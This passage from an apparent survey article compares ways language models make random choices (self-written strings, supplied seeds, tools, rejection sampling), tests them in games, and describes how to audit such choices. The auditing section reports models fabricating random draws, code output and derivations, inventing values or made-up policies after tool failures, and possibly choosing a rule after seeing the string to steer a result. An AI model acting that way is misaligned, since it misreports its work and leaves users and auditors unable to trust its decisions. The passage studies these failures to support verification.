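This is surprising, because a string from a conventional generator should be at least as random as one the model writes. The shortfall must come from how the model uses the string. Misaki and Akiba suggest that a model writes strings of a length and type that it can easily manipulate. This is plausible, since the rolling hash that DeepSeek-R1 often used for unequal targets is sensitive to mistakes, but they didn't test the explanation. One test would be to supply strings that the model had written in earlier runs, which would have the usual length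 and characters but come from outside.

The result may also be due more to the randomness being supplied as a string than to its coming from outside the model. DeepSeek-R1 had to turn the supplied characters into a number before it could choose a word. Gu and colleagues supplied the number itself, which leaves the model much less arithmetic to do.

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* points the other way, with the strings as the main weakness. In its two-string method, each binary digit depends on which string has the character with the higher code at that position. If the model favours the same characters in both strings and writes them independently, either string is equally likely to have the higher code, so the shared preference largely cancels out. (Ties count as 0, which leaves a small bias.)

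On five newer models and five continuous distributions, this method had a smaller Kolmogorov-Smirnov error than both SSoT and a direct request in 24 of 25 combinations. The researchers also measured the error at each stage. In 20 combinations, the final error was within 0.02 of the error just after the comparison, so the later arithmetic, including the conversion to the target distribution, added little error. This fits with the drop in error when the researchers replaced Claude's strings with ones from a conventional generator.

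The difference between the two studies probably comes from the derivation rule. DeepSeek-R1 had to invent its own rule, whereas the two-string prompt specifies every step up to the final conversion. A better source of randomness can improve the result when the rule is simple and fixed.

### Varied answers to open-ended questions

Some requests, such as inventing a name or writing a story, have no list of options. NoveltyBench tests whether a model gives varied answers to such requests. Misaki and Akiba had DeepSeek-R1 answer each of the benchmark's 100 curated questions eight times, and compared SSoT with two methods that supply randomness from outside. In seed injection, the prompt contained a fresh 24-character random string. In the other method, the model could call tools that returned a random whole number or string. The table gives the average number of distinct answers out of eight,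 and a utility score that also reflects their quality.

| Method | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Temperature raised to 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Tool calls | 5.72 | 5.33 |
| Seed injection | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| SSoT | 6.19 | 5.92 |

SSoT produced the most variety overall, but seed injection achieved 87% of its improvement over the baseline. They differed by 19 distinct answers out of 800, a gap that could easily change in a repeat of the test. On product recommendations, SSoT averaged fewer distinct answers (5.86) than seed injection (6.43) or tool calls (6.71). Raising the temperature gave a slightly higher overall utility score than SSoT did.

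Misaki and Akiba argue that a single supplied string makes it harder for a model to use randomness several times, as it might when choosing a story's setting, characters and ending. But SSoT also uses only one string, and a model can split a supplied string into blocks just as it can split its own. Another possible explanation is that only the SSoT prompt included an instruction to extract as much randomness as possible by using the whole string. A fairer comparison would add that instruction to the seed-injection prompt too.

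The tool calls did worse largely because they often failed. DeepSeek-R1 used wrong function names or arguments, and on questions about random choices it gave fewer distinct answers with tools (5.73) than without them (6.07). This is a weakness of one model from May 2025 using unfamiliar tools. The Gemini models in Gu and colleagues' experiments wrote working code, but the seed caused problems.

Variety is also a different goal from following a target distribution. In the nine-way choice, "nine" should come up 36% of the time and every other word 8%. Eight answers that follow those probabilities contain 4.9 different words on average. A model that chose evenly would average 5.5, and one that went through the list in order would give eight. A high NoveltyBench score therefore can't show that a model would follow a target distribution, and a model that does follow one may score lower.

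### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. A program draws values from a distribution that is easy to sample from, then accepts or rejects each one with a probability that corrects for the difference between the two. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models and calls it verbalized rejection sampling. The prompt describes the target and proposal distributions, gives one proposed value, and asks the model whether to accept it. If the model rejects the value, the program sends a new one.

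The model should accept a proposed value *x* with probability *P*(*x*)/(*M* *Q*(*x*)), where *P*(*x*) is the target probability of *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the probability of proposing it, and *M* is the largest value of *P*/*Q*. Suppose the target is 1 with probability 75% and 0 with probability 25%, and an ordinary program proposes each half the time. Then *M* is 1.5, so the model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. Out of 600 proposals, it would keep about 300 ones and 100 zeros, which is the required 75/25 split.

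The program randomly chooses the proposal, and randomness from the model's sampler affects whether the model accepts it. Accepting or rejecting the proposal is itself a biased coin flip, a kind of task that models do badly. In one printed answer, Llama 3.1 correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 with probability one third, wrote that it had no random number generator, and rejected the 0 because a third is less than a half. If it did this every time, it would never output a 0.

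The method still helps because the outside proposals reduce the effect of the model's errors. If the model in the example accepted 43% of the zeros instead of 33%, the share of ones would fall only from 75% to about 70%. For a fair coin, the model should accept every proposal, so it passes on the program's coin flip.

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted answers for each and four ways of wording the target. The table gives the average distance from the target, calculated from their published totals.

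| Model | Direct request | Verbalized rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |

A perfect sampler would average about 0.031 in this test, so the three larger models still had some bias.

To find out how much the random outside proposals contributed, the researchers replaced them with a constant proposal of 1 and adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance probability equalled the probability they wanted. Llama's average distance was 0.117, smaller than with a direct request but about twice as large as with random proposals. GPT-4.1 nano did worse than with a direct request. So the wording of the prompt helps some models, but much of the improvement depends on the random proposals.

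In the test without random proposals, Llama usually left *M* out of its calculation. Telling it to include *M* made the results worse, raising the distance from 0.117 to 0.183 in that test and from 0.060 to 0.073 in the full method. Xiao and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

A program that can flip a fair coin can also draw from the 75/25 target directly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an external sampler is efficient and unbiased when one is available. They are more interested in whether a model can carry out a random procedure in ordinary language, and they suggest that the approach might eventually work for targets that people can describe but not write as a formula. Handling such targets would be a stronger reason to use the approach, but their experiments cover only targets with known probabilities.

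### Cost, parallel use and points of failure

The methods differ in how many requests they need and in what can go wrong.

| Method | Source of randomness | Requests per choice | Main points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated string | Sampler | One | Repeated strings, arithmetic |
| Number or string in the prompt | User's generator | One | Arithmetic, probabilities adjusted to fit the number |
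| Generator simulated by hand | Supplied seed | One | Large multiplications, predictable seeds |
| Custom random tool | Tool's generator | Two or more | Failed calls, repeated seeds |
| Verbalized rejection sampling | User's generator and sampler | One to two on average | Biased decisions to accept |

SSoT and supplied numbers suit large batches because every request is independent. A custom tool is less convenient, since the user's software must run the tool and send the result back before the model can answer. With verbalized rejection sampling, the user can send several proposals at once, but doesn't know in advance how many the model will accept. For a single choice, the user should take the first accepted proposal in an order fixed beforehand.

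Answer length matters as well as the number of requests. Self-generated strings and hand calculations add text to every answer, and the two-string method adds even more. A supplied number needs only a short conversion. No conversion is needed if the user's program knows the options and probabilities, because the program can make the choice itself and give the model the result.

Sometimes only the model can work out the probabilities, as when it decides how often to inspect each server. Putting the random number in the prompt is then less safe, because the model sees it before setting the probabilities and could adjust them to get a particular answer. With a tool, the model can commit to the probabilities before requesting the number. The tool can also keep a record so that others can check the choice later.

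Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampler tool that keeps its state between calls. A pseudo-random number generator updates an internal state with each number it produces, and the next number depends on that state. A sandbox that starts afresh for every request loses the state, so the generator may begin again from the same seed. A persistent tool would need only one unpredictable seed and would continue its sequence across requests, even in separate conversations. If it also accepted a list of options and probabilities, the model wouldn't have to do any arithmetic.

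The researchers see such a tool as a practical solution for agents that often make random choices, since simulating a generator or converting numbers by reasoning takes a lot of computation each time. They haven't built or tested one. The model would still have to call the tool whenever a random choice is needed, send it the right probabilities and act on the result.

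## Play against opponents who look for patterns

A slightly biased choice does little harm when a model invents a story, but an opponent in a game can exploit the bias. Games are a harder test than counting how often each move comes up, because an opponent can also exploit patterns in the order of the moves.

### Why a biased player loses

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p*, an opponent who always shows tails gains 2*p* − 1 points per round on average, or 20 points over 100 rounds when *p* is 0.6. If *p* is 0.5, the average gain is zero whatever the opponent does. The same reasoning applies to the other player. The game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is therefore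 for both to show each side half the time at random.

A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models play 50 rounds of matching pennies. When the prompt asked only for a move, the three larger models came close to 50/50 by alternating. In some matches at temperature zero, the frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly and one player still won every round. This can happen if both players alternate in step, because their coins always agree and one player wins whenever they do.

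### Rock, paper, scissors with a string

Misaki and Akiba tested SSoT in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The model, apparently DeepSeek-R1, played 100 games against each of ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. A win scored 1 and a loss −1. The researchers compared a prompt that used SSoT with one that asked for equilibrium play without a string and one that just told the model to play to win and vary its moves.

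With a string, the model's average score was near zero. It scored lower when the prompt asked for equilibrium play without a string, and it lost consistently when told only to play to win.

A player who chooses among the three moves perfectly at random wins, loses and ties equally often, and so breaks even on average against any opponent. The average score over ten such matches would usually fall within 5 points of zero. A player who chose rock 40% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 27% would lose about 13 points per match to an opponent who always played paper. The result therefore makes a large bias unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed, especially if the programs needed many games to find it.

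The programs had access to all the earlier moves, but the model did not. Each of its moves came from a new request with the same wording, so the moves were independent and their order contained no pattern for the programs to learn. The programs could exploit only a preference for certain moves. A model given the earlier rounds might respond to them predictably, even when it uses a string, but Misaki and Akiba didn't test this.

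Playing at random also means giving up the chance to beat a weak opponent. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had models play 300-round matches against 15 programs with exploitable patterns. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same programs. A language model can therefore exploit an opponent's patterns as well as have its own exploited.

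### The server patrol

In Gu and colleagues' server-guarding task, inspecting all four servers equally often limits an attacker's success rate to 75%. The researchers ran the task 1,024 times on each of three Gemini models, with a prompt that told the models to give every server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of runs and server B in 29.7%, but A in only 0.2% and D in 0.1%. An attacker who always chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. The success rate was also 99.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

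Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the inspection frequencies and didn't run an actual attacker, so the rates assume that the attacker already knows which server the model neglects. An attacker could learn this from a few dozen observations, because Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever inspects A or D.

### A game with unequal prizes

The patrol prompt gave the models the right probabilities, but in many games a player has to work them out. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. The table shows the prizes when the base prize is $100.

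| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row *k* × $100, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must give the other the same expected payoff from either action. If Row plays Top with probability *q*, Column earns 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*) from Left and 200*q* + 100(1 − *q*) from Right, which are equal only when *q* is 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability *r*, Row earns 100*kr* + 100(1 − *r*) from Top and 100*r* + 200(1 − *r*) from Bottom, which are equal when *r* is 1/*k*. Raising Row's prize therefore changes only how Column should play.

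This is counterintuitive, and human players got it wrong in an earlier experiment, where 96% chose Top when *k* was 8. A Column player who expects this can play Right and earn almost $200 per game, instead of the equilibrium average of $150.

Foster gave the game to six models. Anyone can download Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are available only through their companies' services. The models made each decision in a new conversation. Foster varied the prizes, the letters that labelled the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

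When *k* was 8, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their decisions as Row, after reasoning about the game. Many worked out the equilibrium first. Foster read a sample of replies in full. All 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 16 from Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium correctly, then gave reasons for choosing a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one."

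Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its decisions as Row. When *k* was 2, the models' choices split evenly between Top and Bottom only because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts.

### Stated probabilities and a random-number tool

In a second task, which had no opponent, the model had to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

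When the probabilities were unequal, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so every time, Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 decisions, and Nemotron did so in all but 46 of 3,840. Qwen3.8's average error, the gap between the observed and stated percentages, rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first.

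Showing the models their earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. In sequences of ten 50/50 decisions, five of the models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would usually be right. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences in 48.

Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to call it and how to use the number. In the table, values before the arrow are without the tool and values after it are with the tool. Errors are in percentage points. The tool-use figures cover only games in which *k* was 4 or 8. The last column shows how much more an informed opponent could earn than in equilibrium.

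| Model | Error, stated probabilities | Error, game | Game decisions using the tool | Opponent's extra earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 → 2.1 | 17.3 → 2.2 | 99% | 25.8% → −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 → 2.7 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 85% | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 → 3.0 | 17.1 → 12.0 | 62% | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 → 0.9 | 18.5 → 19.1 | 7% | 24.1% → 11.1% |
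| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 → 1.4 | 22.2 → 8.5 | 62% | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 → 1.0 | 25.2 → 5.4 | 94% | 56.2% → 13.7% |

When the probabilities were stated, the tool almost completely solved the problem. All six models used it in at least 99% of decisions, and the remaining errors were about what chance would produce in samples of this size.

With the tool, the opponent's extra earnings in the game were statistically indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna, but not against the other four models. Gemini used the tool every time when *k* was 2, but in only 38% of decisions when *k* was 8. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when *k* was 2, but hardly ever when *k* was larger. When *k* was 2, the tool stopped Gemma 4 from always choosing the first-listed action, which made it less exploitable overall. Its error still rose slightly. Removing the habit could not lower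 the error because the measure combines both listing orders and had never counted it.

Foster did not test self-generated strings. The tool results show that these models can turn a random number into a choice, but not how well the models would have done with a string of their own.

### Finding the probabilities, deciding to randomize and carrying it out

To play a mixed strategy, a model must find the right probabilities, decide to randomize, and make a choice that follows those probabilities. It can fail at any of these steps.

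Nemotron seems to have had trouble finding the probabilities. It used the tool in 94% of decisions when *k* was 4 or 8, but as Column it chose Left 31% of the time when *k* was 8, far above the correct 12.5%. Gemma 4 could calculate the equilibrium and use the tool accurately, but it usually decided on a single action instead of randomizing. In server patrol, the prompt already included the probabilities and an instruction to randomize, so the Gemini models' failure there was in carrying out the strategy.

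*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether models choose to randomize when they don't have to produce the randomness themselves. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds and raced one unused horse per round. Choosing uniformly at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each move, a program privately suggested a randomly chosen horse to each model. The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestions under every prompt. The stronger models followed them more often when told that random play was the equilibrium, but they stopped randomizing against weaker opponents whose habits they could exploit. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

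How a prompt describes the game also matters. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that models could work out the right strategy for an asymmetric version of matching pennies but didn't carry it out. The paper then presented a similar game as a business decision, in which a start-up chooses between a luxury and an affordable product and a larger rival tries to match its choice. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the choices match. If the rival's only aim is to minimise those earnings, the start-up should choose luxury 60% of the time. Given this description, the models were much less likely to consider a mixed strategy and instead tried to guess what the rival would do.

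A self-generated string helps a model carry out the strategy. With the SSoT prompt for games, the model also doesn't have to decide whether to randomize, because the prompt tells it to choose its move from the equilibrium probabilities. But the prompt doesn't include those probabilities. That made little difference in rock, paper, scissors, where they are well known, but in Foster's game a model could follow the prompt and still use the wrong probabilities.

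### What an opponent with a copy of the model could learn

Many people use the same few models, so an opponent may be able to run the same model and reproduce its reasoning. In one reply that Yang and Zhang print, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the luxury product on the grounds that the rival would expect it to go for the $15 million. A rival who ran the same prompt a few times might see this argument and choose luxury too, leaving the start-up with nothing.

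West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had models play rock, paper, scissors against a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move before each round and countered the most likely one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's post-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. In a hiding game where uniformly random choices would escape the seeker about 86% of the time, the base model escaped 76% of the time and the post-trained version 31%.

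Reading the probabilities this way is less useful against a model that writes a string first, because the network computes the move's probabilities only after writing the string, and they depend on characters the opponent doesn't have. But the opponent could still run the same prompt 1,000 times and count the moves. If a bias remains, the opponent can exploit it in every later game. When each round is worth one point, as in matching pennies, the opponent's average gain per round is at most twice the total variation distance from even play. Against a 55/45 split, the opponent would therefore gain an average of 0.1 points per round.

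Even a small number of runs can help an opponent. To measure the opponent's extra earnings, Foster chose the opponent's best action from half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. For Haiku, Luna and Gemini, the first half was only five replies, but against these models without the tool, the opponent still earned 16% to 26% more than in equilibrium. Foster points out that an opponent who has played against one user's model could use that experience to beat other users of the same model.

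An opponent with a copy of the model can't tell which string it will write in a particular game, provided that its strings rarely repeat and the sampler's seed stays secret. The string also has to stay hidden until both players have moved, because an opponent who sees it earlier could apply the derivation rule and work out the move in time to counter it.

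## Checking that the stated random procedure was followed

Suppose a school uses a model to break a tie between two applicants. The model writes the string xK9mQ3p2, adds the character codes to get 655, points out that 655 is odd, and answers "tails". The applicant who needed heads may want proof that this was a real coin flip.

### Four things to check

The reply raises four separate questions:

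- Did the model write the string before it settled on an answer?
- Did it fix the derivation rule before it saw the string, including which side an odd total would mean?
- Is the arithmetic right?
- Does the answer follow from the result?

Anyone with a table of character codes can redo the sum to check that the arithmetic is right and that the answer follows from it. But this can't show whether the model chose the string and the rule before the answer. A model that had already chosen tails could write a string with an odd total, or write any string and then find a rule that gives tails. In both cases, the finished reply would look the same as one that followed the procedure.

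A reasoning model writes a trace before its reply, so the order of the reply doesn't show whether the model set out its calculation before writing the string. In one 30/70 coin flip that Misaki and Akiba print, DeepSeek-R1's reply gives the string and then explains the rule, but its trace sets out the calculation and then gives the string. The trace's order is better for a fair flip, but someone who saw only the reply couldn't know the model had used it. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote its fable about a lemur, it tried out several strings in the trace before giving one in the reply. Trying several strings is harmless in a story, but in a lottery it would let a model discard results it didn't want.

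A derivation can also include unsupported or false claims about how the string was used. In the fable, the model calculated five sums and remainders correctly, but it also wrote that the lemur's name, Zephyr, came from the characters "jK9", with no calculation to connect them. It also wrote that all 20 characters of the string had influenced the story, but the string has 25.

### When the explanation isn't the cause

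Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may make up its derivation, but they don't report how often this happens. Irregular found a related case in which the coding agent GPT-5.2-Codex wrote one password in its reasoning and gave the user a different one, apparently because it made up a new password while writing the reply. In a lottery, a model could likewise derive the result from one string and show the user another. Irregular calls the password case strange, and a single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

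More evidence comes from research on reasoning in general, where a common test is to put a hint to the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises two such studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the prompt influences the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which the model can go straight from the prompt to the answer. Unfaithful reasoning may still look sufficient, because a reader who follows it reaches the same answer. The better test is whether the reasoning is necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. For example, a derivation that ends with "655 is odd, so tails" looks sufficient, but it wasn't necessary if the model would have answered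 "tails" after any string.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. It compared when a model's internal state pointed to the final answer with when that answer appeared in the text. The two often didn't match, usually because the model kept reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the benchmarks didn't test random choices, so the mismatch rate for coin flips could be higher or lower.

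There is some reason to expect a model to report a string derivation faithfully. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can answer "tails" without reasoning, since that is always an acceptable result of a coin flip, but it has to calculate to write down a correct total for 32 characters. A correct total for a long string therefore suggests that the model did the sum, though not that it chose the string and the rule fairly. A rule that uses only the first character provides much weaker evidence, because the model can find the result with almost no calculation.

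The frequencies also suggest that the string usually affects the answer. GPT-4o always answered "tails" when asked directly for a 30/70 coin, but not with SSoT. If it had settled on "tails" each time before writing the string, it would still have always answered "tails" with SSoT. This is evidence about the runs as a group, and the derivation in any single run could still be made up.

Asking the model whether it used the string is not a reliable check. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that reasoning models don't acknowledge the influence of reasoning in their own traces on their outputs.

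### False reports of draws and code

In Foster's stated-probability task without the random-number tool, models often reported the outcome of a random draw that never happened, such as a die roll. A keyword search found such reports in 82% of Nemotron's replies, 65% of Gemma 4's and 36% of Gemini's. These percentages are approximate because a keyword can also match a hypothetical outcome.

When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 decisions. Random draws at those probabilities would have produced the less likely letter about 666 times. Each reply is plausible as a report of a random draw, but they can't all be accurate.

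Models also make false claims about running code. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) includes four real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running a program. Users caught some of the false claims and did not comment on others. The paper also points out that models often work out the result of short code correctly without running it, and the user cannot tell from the reply, so a correct result does not prove that a program ran.

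Sometimes a requested tool doesn't run partly because of the surrounding software. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers from commercial models in runs where no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained the result the model expected the tool to return. If the tool were a random-number generator, the model would have made up the number.

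A tool that runs but returns nothing useful creates a similar risk. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or declined by citing a made-up policy or limit. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a value that was empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable. A random-number tool should therefore report its failures explicitly, and an auditor should take the returned number from the tool's log rather than from the model's account.

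### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Checking is harder when the provider withholds the trace. Foster received full traces from the three open-weight models, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned only summaries. In the stated-probability task, 99.7% of Gemma 4's replies mentioned a coin, a die or some other random device, compared with 10% for GPT-6 Luna. Foster's data can't show whether Luna reasons differently or its summaries leave such details out.

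A summary could also leave out a discarded string or a change of rule, the details an applicant would most want to see. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research suggesting that internal traces may be more faithful than visible outputs, so the hidden text could be better evidence. SSoT reduces the problem by having the model show the string and the calculation in its visible reply. Users can then check the arithmetic, but they still can't see the hidden text that came before the reply.

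### Choosing the rule after seeing the string

The string xK9mQ3p2 gives tails under sum-mod because the sum of its character codes is odd. Three other rules would give heads, because the code of its first character (120), the sum of its digits (14) and its number of capital letters (2) are all even. Each of these rules sounds reasonable, and each calculation is correct. A valid-looking derivation therefore proves little unless the rule was fixed in advance.

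Suppose a model can choose among four independent rules after seeing the string, and each rule gives heads or tails with equal probability. All four give tails with probability (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 16, so a model that prefers heads can find a rule that gives it the other 15 times. More generally, if an option should have probability *p* and the model has *m* independent rules, the probability that at least one rule selects that option is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. In the nine-way choice, the model could justify picking an option with a target of 8% in 28% of cases with four rules and 57% with ten.

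Rules that use the same string aren't always independent. For a coin flip, a rolling hash with an odd base always gives the same result as sum-mod, because multiplying a character code by an odd number doesn't change whether it is odd or even. But two opposite rules, such as sum-mod and sum-mod with heads and tails swapped, are enough to justify any result, because one of them always gives that result.

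A model can choose how to turn a random number into a decision even when the number comes from outside. In Foster's experiment with a tool, a model could use either of two rules. It could choose the named letter if the random number was below the stated probability *π*, or it could choose that letter if the number was at least 1 − *π*. Both rules give the right probability, but at 50/50 they always give opposite answers, so one of them fits whatever the model chooses. Gemma 4's answers matched the second rule in 201 of its 480 decisions at 50/50, but in only 31 of 3,840 at other probabilities. Its split at 50/50 was close to even, so there is no sign that it was steering the result. But an auditor who accepted either rule would have approved all 480 answers, including any that the model had picked before choosing a rule.

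A model might steer the result unintentionally, for example by rechecking its work only when the result looks surprising. If it flipped a fair coin by one rule and switched to a second, independent rule whenever the first gave tails, heads would come up 75% of the time.

The people running the model can also select a result. A school could send the same prompt four times and show only the reply it liked best. The model would have written every word of that reply, and inspecting it could not reveal the other three.

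### What repeated runs can show

An auditor can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the bias. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a fair coin raises a false alarm 5% of the time. To detect a coin that lands heads with probability *p* in 80% of audits, the auditor needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]<sup>2</sup>

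flips.

| Actual probability of heads | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

With 194 flips, the test flags the coin if heads comes up at most 83 times or at least 111 times. Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many flips. Foster collected 1,440 replies from the open-weight models for each combination of prize and role. That gave about an 88% chance of detecting a 55/45 split after allowing for six separate tests.

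Rare steering is hard to detect by counting outcomes. If a model follows the procedure in 98% of runs and picks heads in the other 2%, heads comes up 51% of the time. Auditors would need nearly 20,000 flips to have a good chance of detecting that bias.

The overall share of each choice can also be correct even when particular wordings produce large biases. In one version of Foster's game, Nemotron, answering without reasoning, chose Left 50.4% of the time overall. The share was 92.5% when Left was labeled Z and came first in the prompt, but only 17.5% when it was labeled W and came second. The auditor should therefore repeat the exact prompt from the disputed decision, with the applicants' real names in their original order, and then again with the names swapped.

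If the exact prompt gives heads half the time, each applicant probably had a fair chance in the original run, provided that the school used the same model and settings and ran the prompt only once. But the model may still not have followed the procedure it described. Its first draw could choose heads or tails with equal probability, and it could then write a string to match. Heads would still come up half the time, even though the model chose each result before writing the string that supposedly produced it.

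### Editing the string

A more direct test changes the string to see whether the answer changes too. *LIFT* (2025) uses edits like this to measure faithfulness, and then trains models to be more faithful. If *q* is the question, *r* the reasoning, *a* the answer and *r*′ the reasoning with one step altered, the effect of that step is

log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*′).

Suppose the probability of "tails" is 0.98 after the original reasoning. If editing a step reduces it to 0.02, the score is about 3.9 with natural logarithms, so the step mattered a great deal. If the probability falls only to 0.97, the score is about 0.01, so the step made almost no difference.

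For a coin flip, the auditor could test whether the calculation depends on the characters by changing the last character of xK9mQ3p2 from 2 to 3, deleting everything after the string and letting the model continue. Under sum-mod, the answer should change to heads. To test whether the answer depends on the calculation, the auditor could keep the original string, change the total from 655 to 656 and let the model write only the conclusion.

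These tests require control over the model's text and, for the formula, its probabilities. This is feasible with an open-weight model but often not with a commercial service. The tests also can't detect a model that chose its string to get a particular result, because its answer still follows from the string.

### Fixing the rule and letting software apply it

The simplest remedy is to put the whole rule in the prompt, such as "Add all the character codes, then answer heads if the total is even and tails if it is odd." This fixes the rule before the model writes the string. It also makes the arithmetic easy to check, because each string has only one correct result.

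Having a program read the string and apply the rule is better still. The model then can't miscalculate or give an answer that doesn't follow from its string. It could still write the string with a result in mind, which is easier when it knows the rule. If the school reveals the rule only after the model has written the string, the school needs to prove that it didn't change the rule in the meantime.

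### Committing to a string before anyone knows the result

Manuel Blum solved a similar problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). Two people who don't trust each other want to flip a coin over the phone. One first makes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope because the other person can't see the contents and the sender can't change them. The other person then calls heads or tails, and the sender opens the envelope.

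Blum's version relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A modern version can use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint, or to recover an unpredictable text from its fingerprint. The school could combine the model's string with one from an outsider as follows:

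1. The school publishes the rule and states which applicant wins on an even total.
2. The model writes a string. The school's software attaches a long secret random number to it and publishes the fingerprint of the two together.
3. The outsider sends a string.
4. The school reveals the model's string and the secret number.
5. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint, add up the character codes of both strings and see who won.

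The secret number is necessary because models often generate the same strings. Without it, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of common strings, such as Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent password, and look for a match.

One fair and independent total is enough to make the combined result fair, just as one fair character is enough within a single string. The procedure also proves that the school fixed the rule and the model's string before anyone could know the result. If the outsider's total is fair and the school can't predict it, the result is fair even if the model was biased toward heads or the school asked for a hundred strings and picked one. A dishonest outsider can bias the result if the model's strings are predictable. Claude's passwords usually had odd totals, so an outsider who wanted an odd combined total could send a string with an even total and succeed 68% of the time.

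The school also learns the result before it opens the commitment, and could refuse to open it if it dislikes the result. The published rules should therefore specify who wins if the school refuses. The two applicants could also run Blum's protocol between themselves, so the model's string is useful here only if one side needs a contribution from the model.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times for anyone to use. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. NIST runs one that issues 512 random bits every minute. Each record includes a digital signature and a link to the previous record, so later changes can be detected.

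To use a beacon, the school first publishes the applicants' names, the rule and the exact future time of the number it will use. When the number appears, a program applies the rule to it. Anyone can repeat the calculation, even years later. The time must be in the future because a school that could pick from the past hour could use whichever of 60 numbers it preferred.

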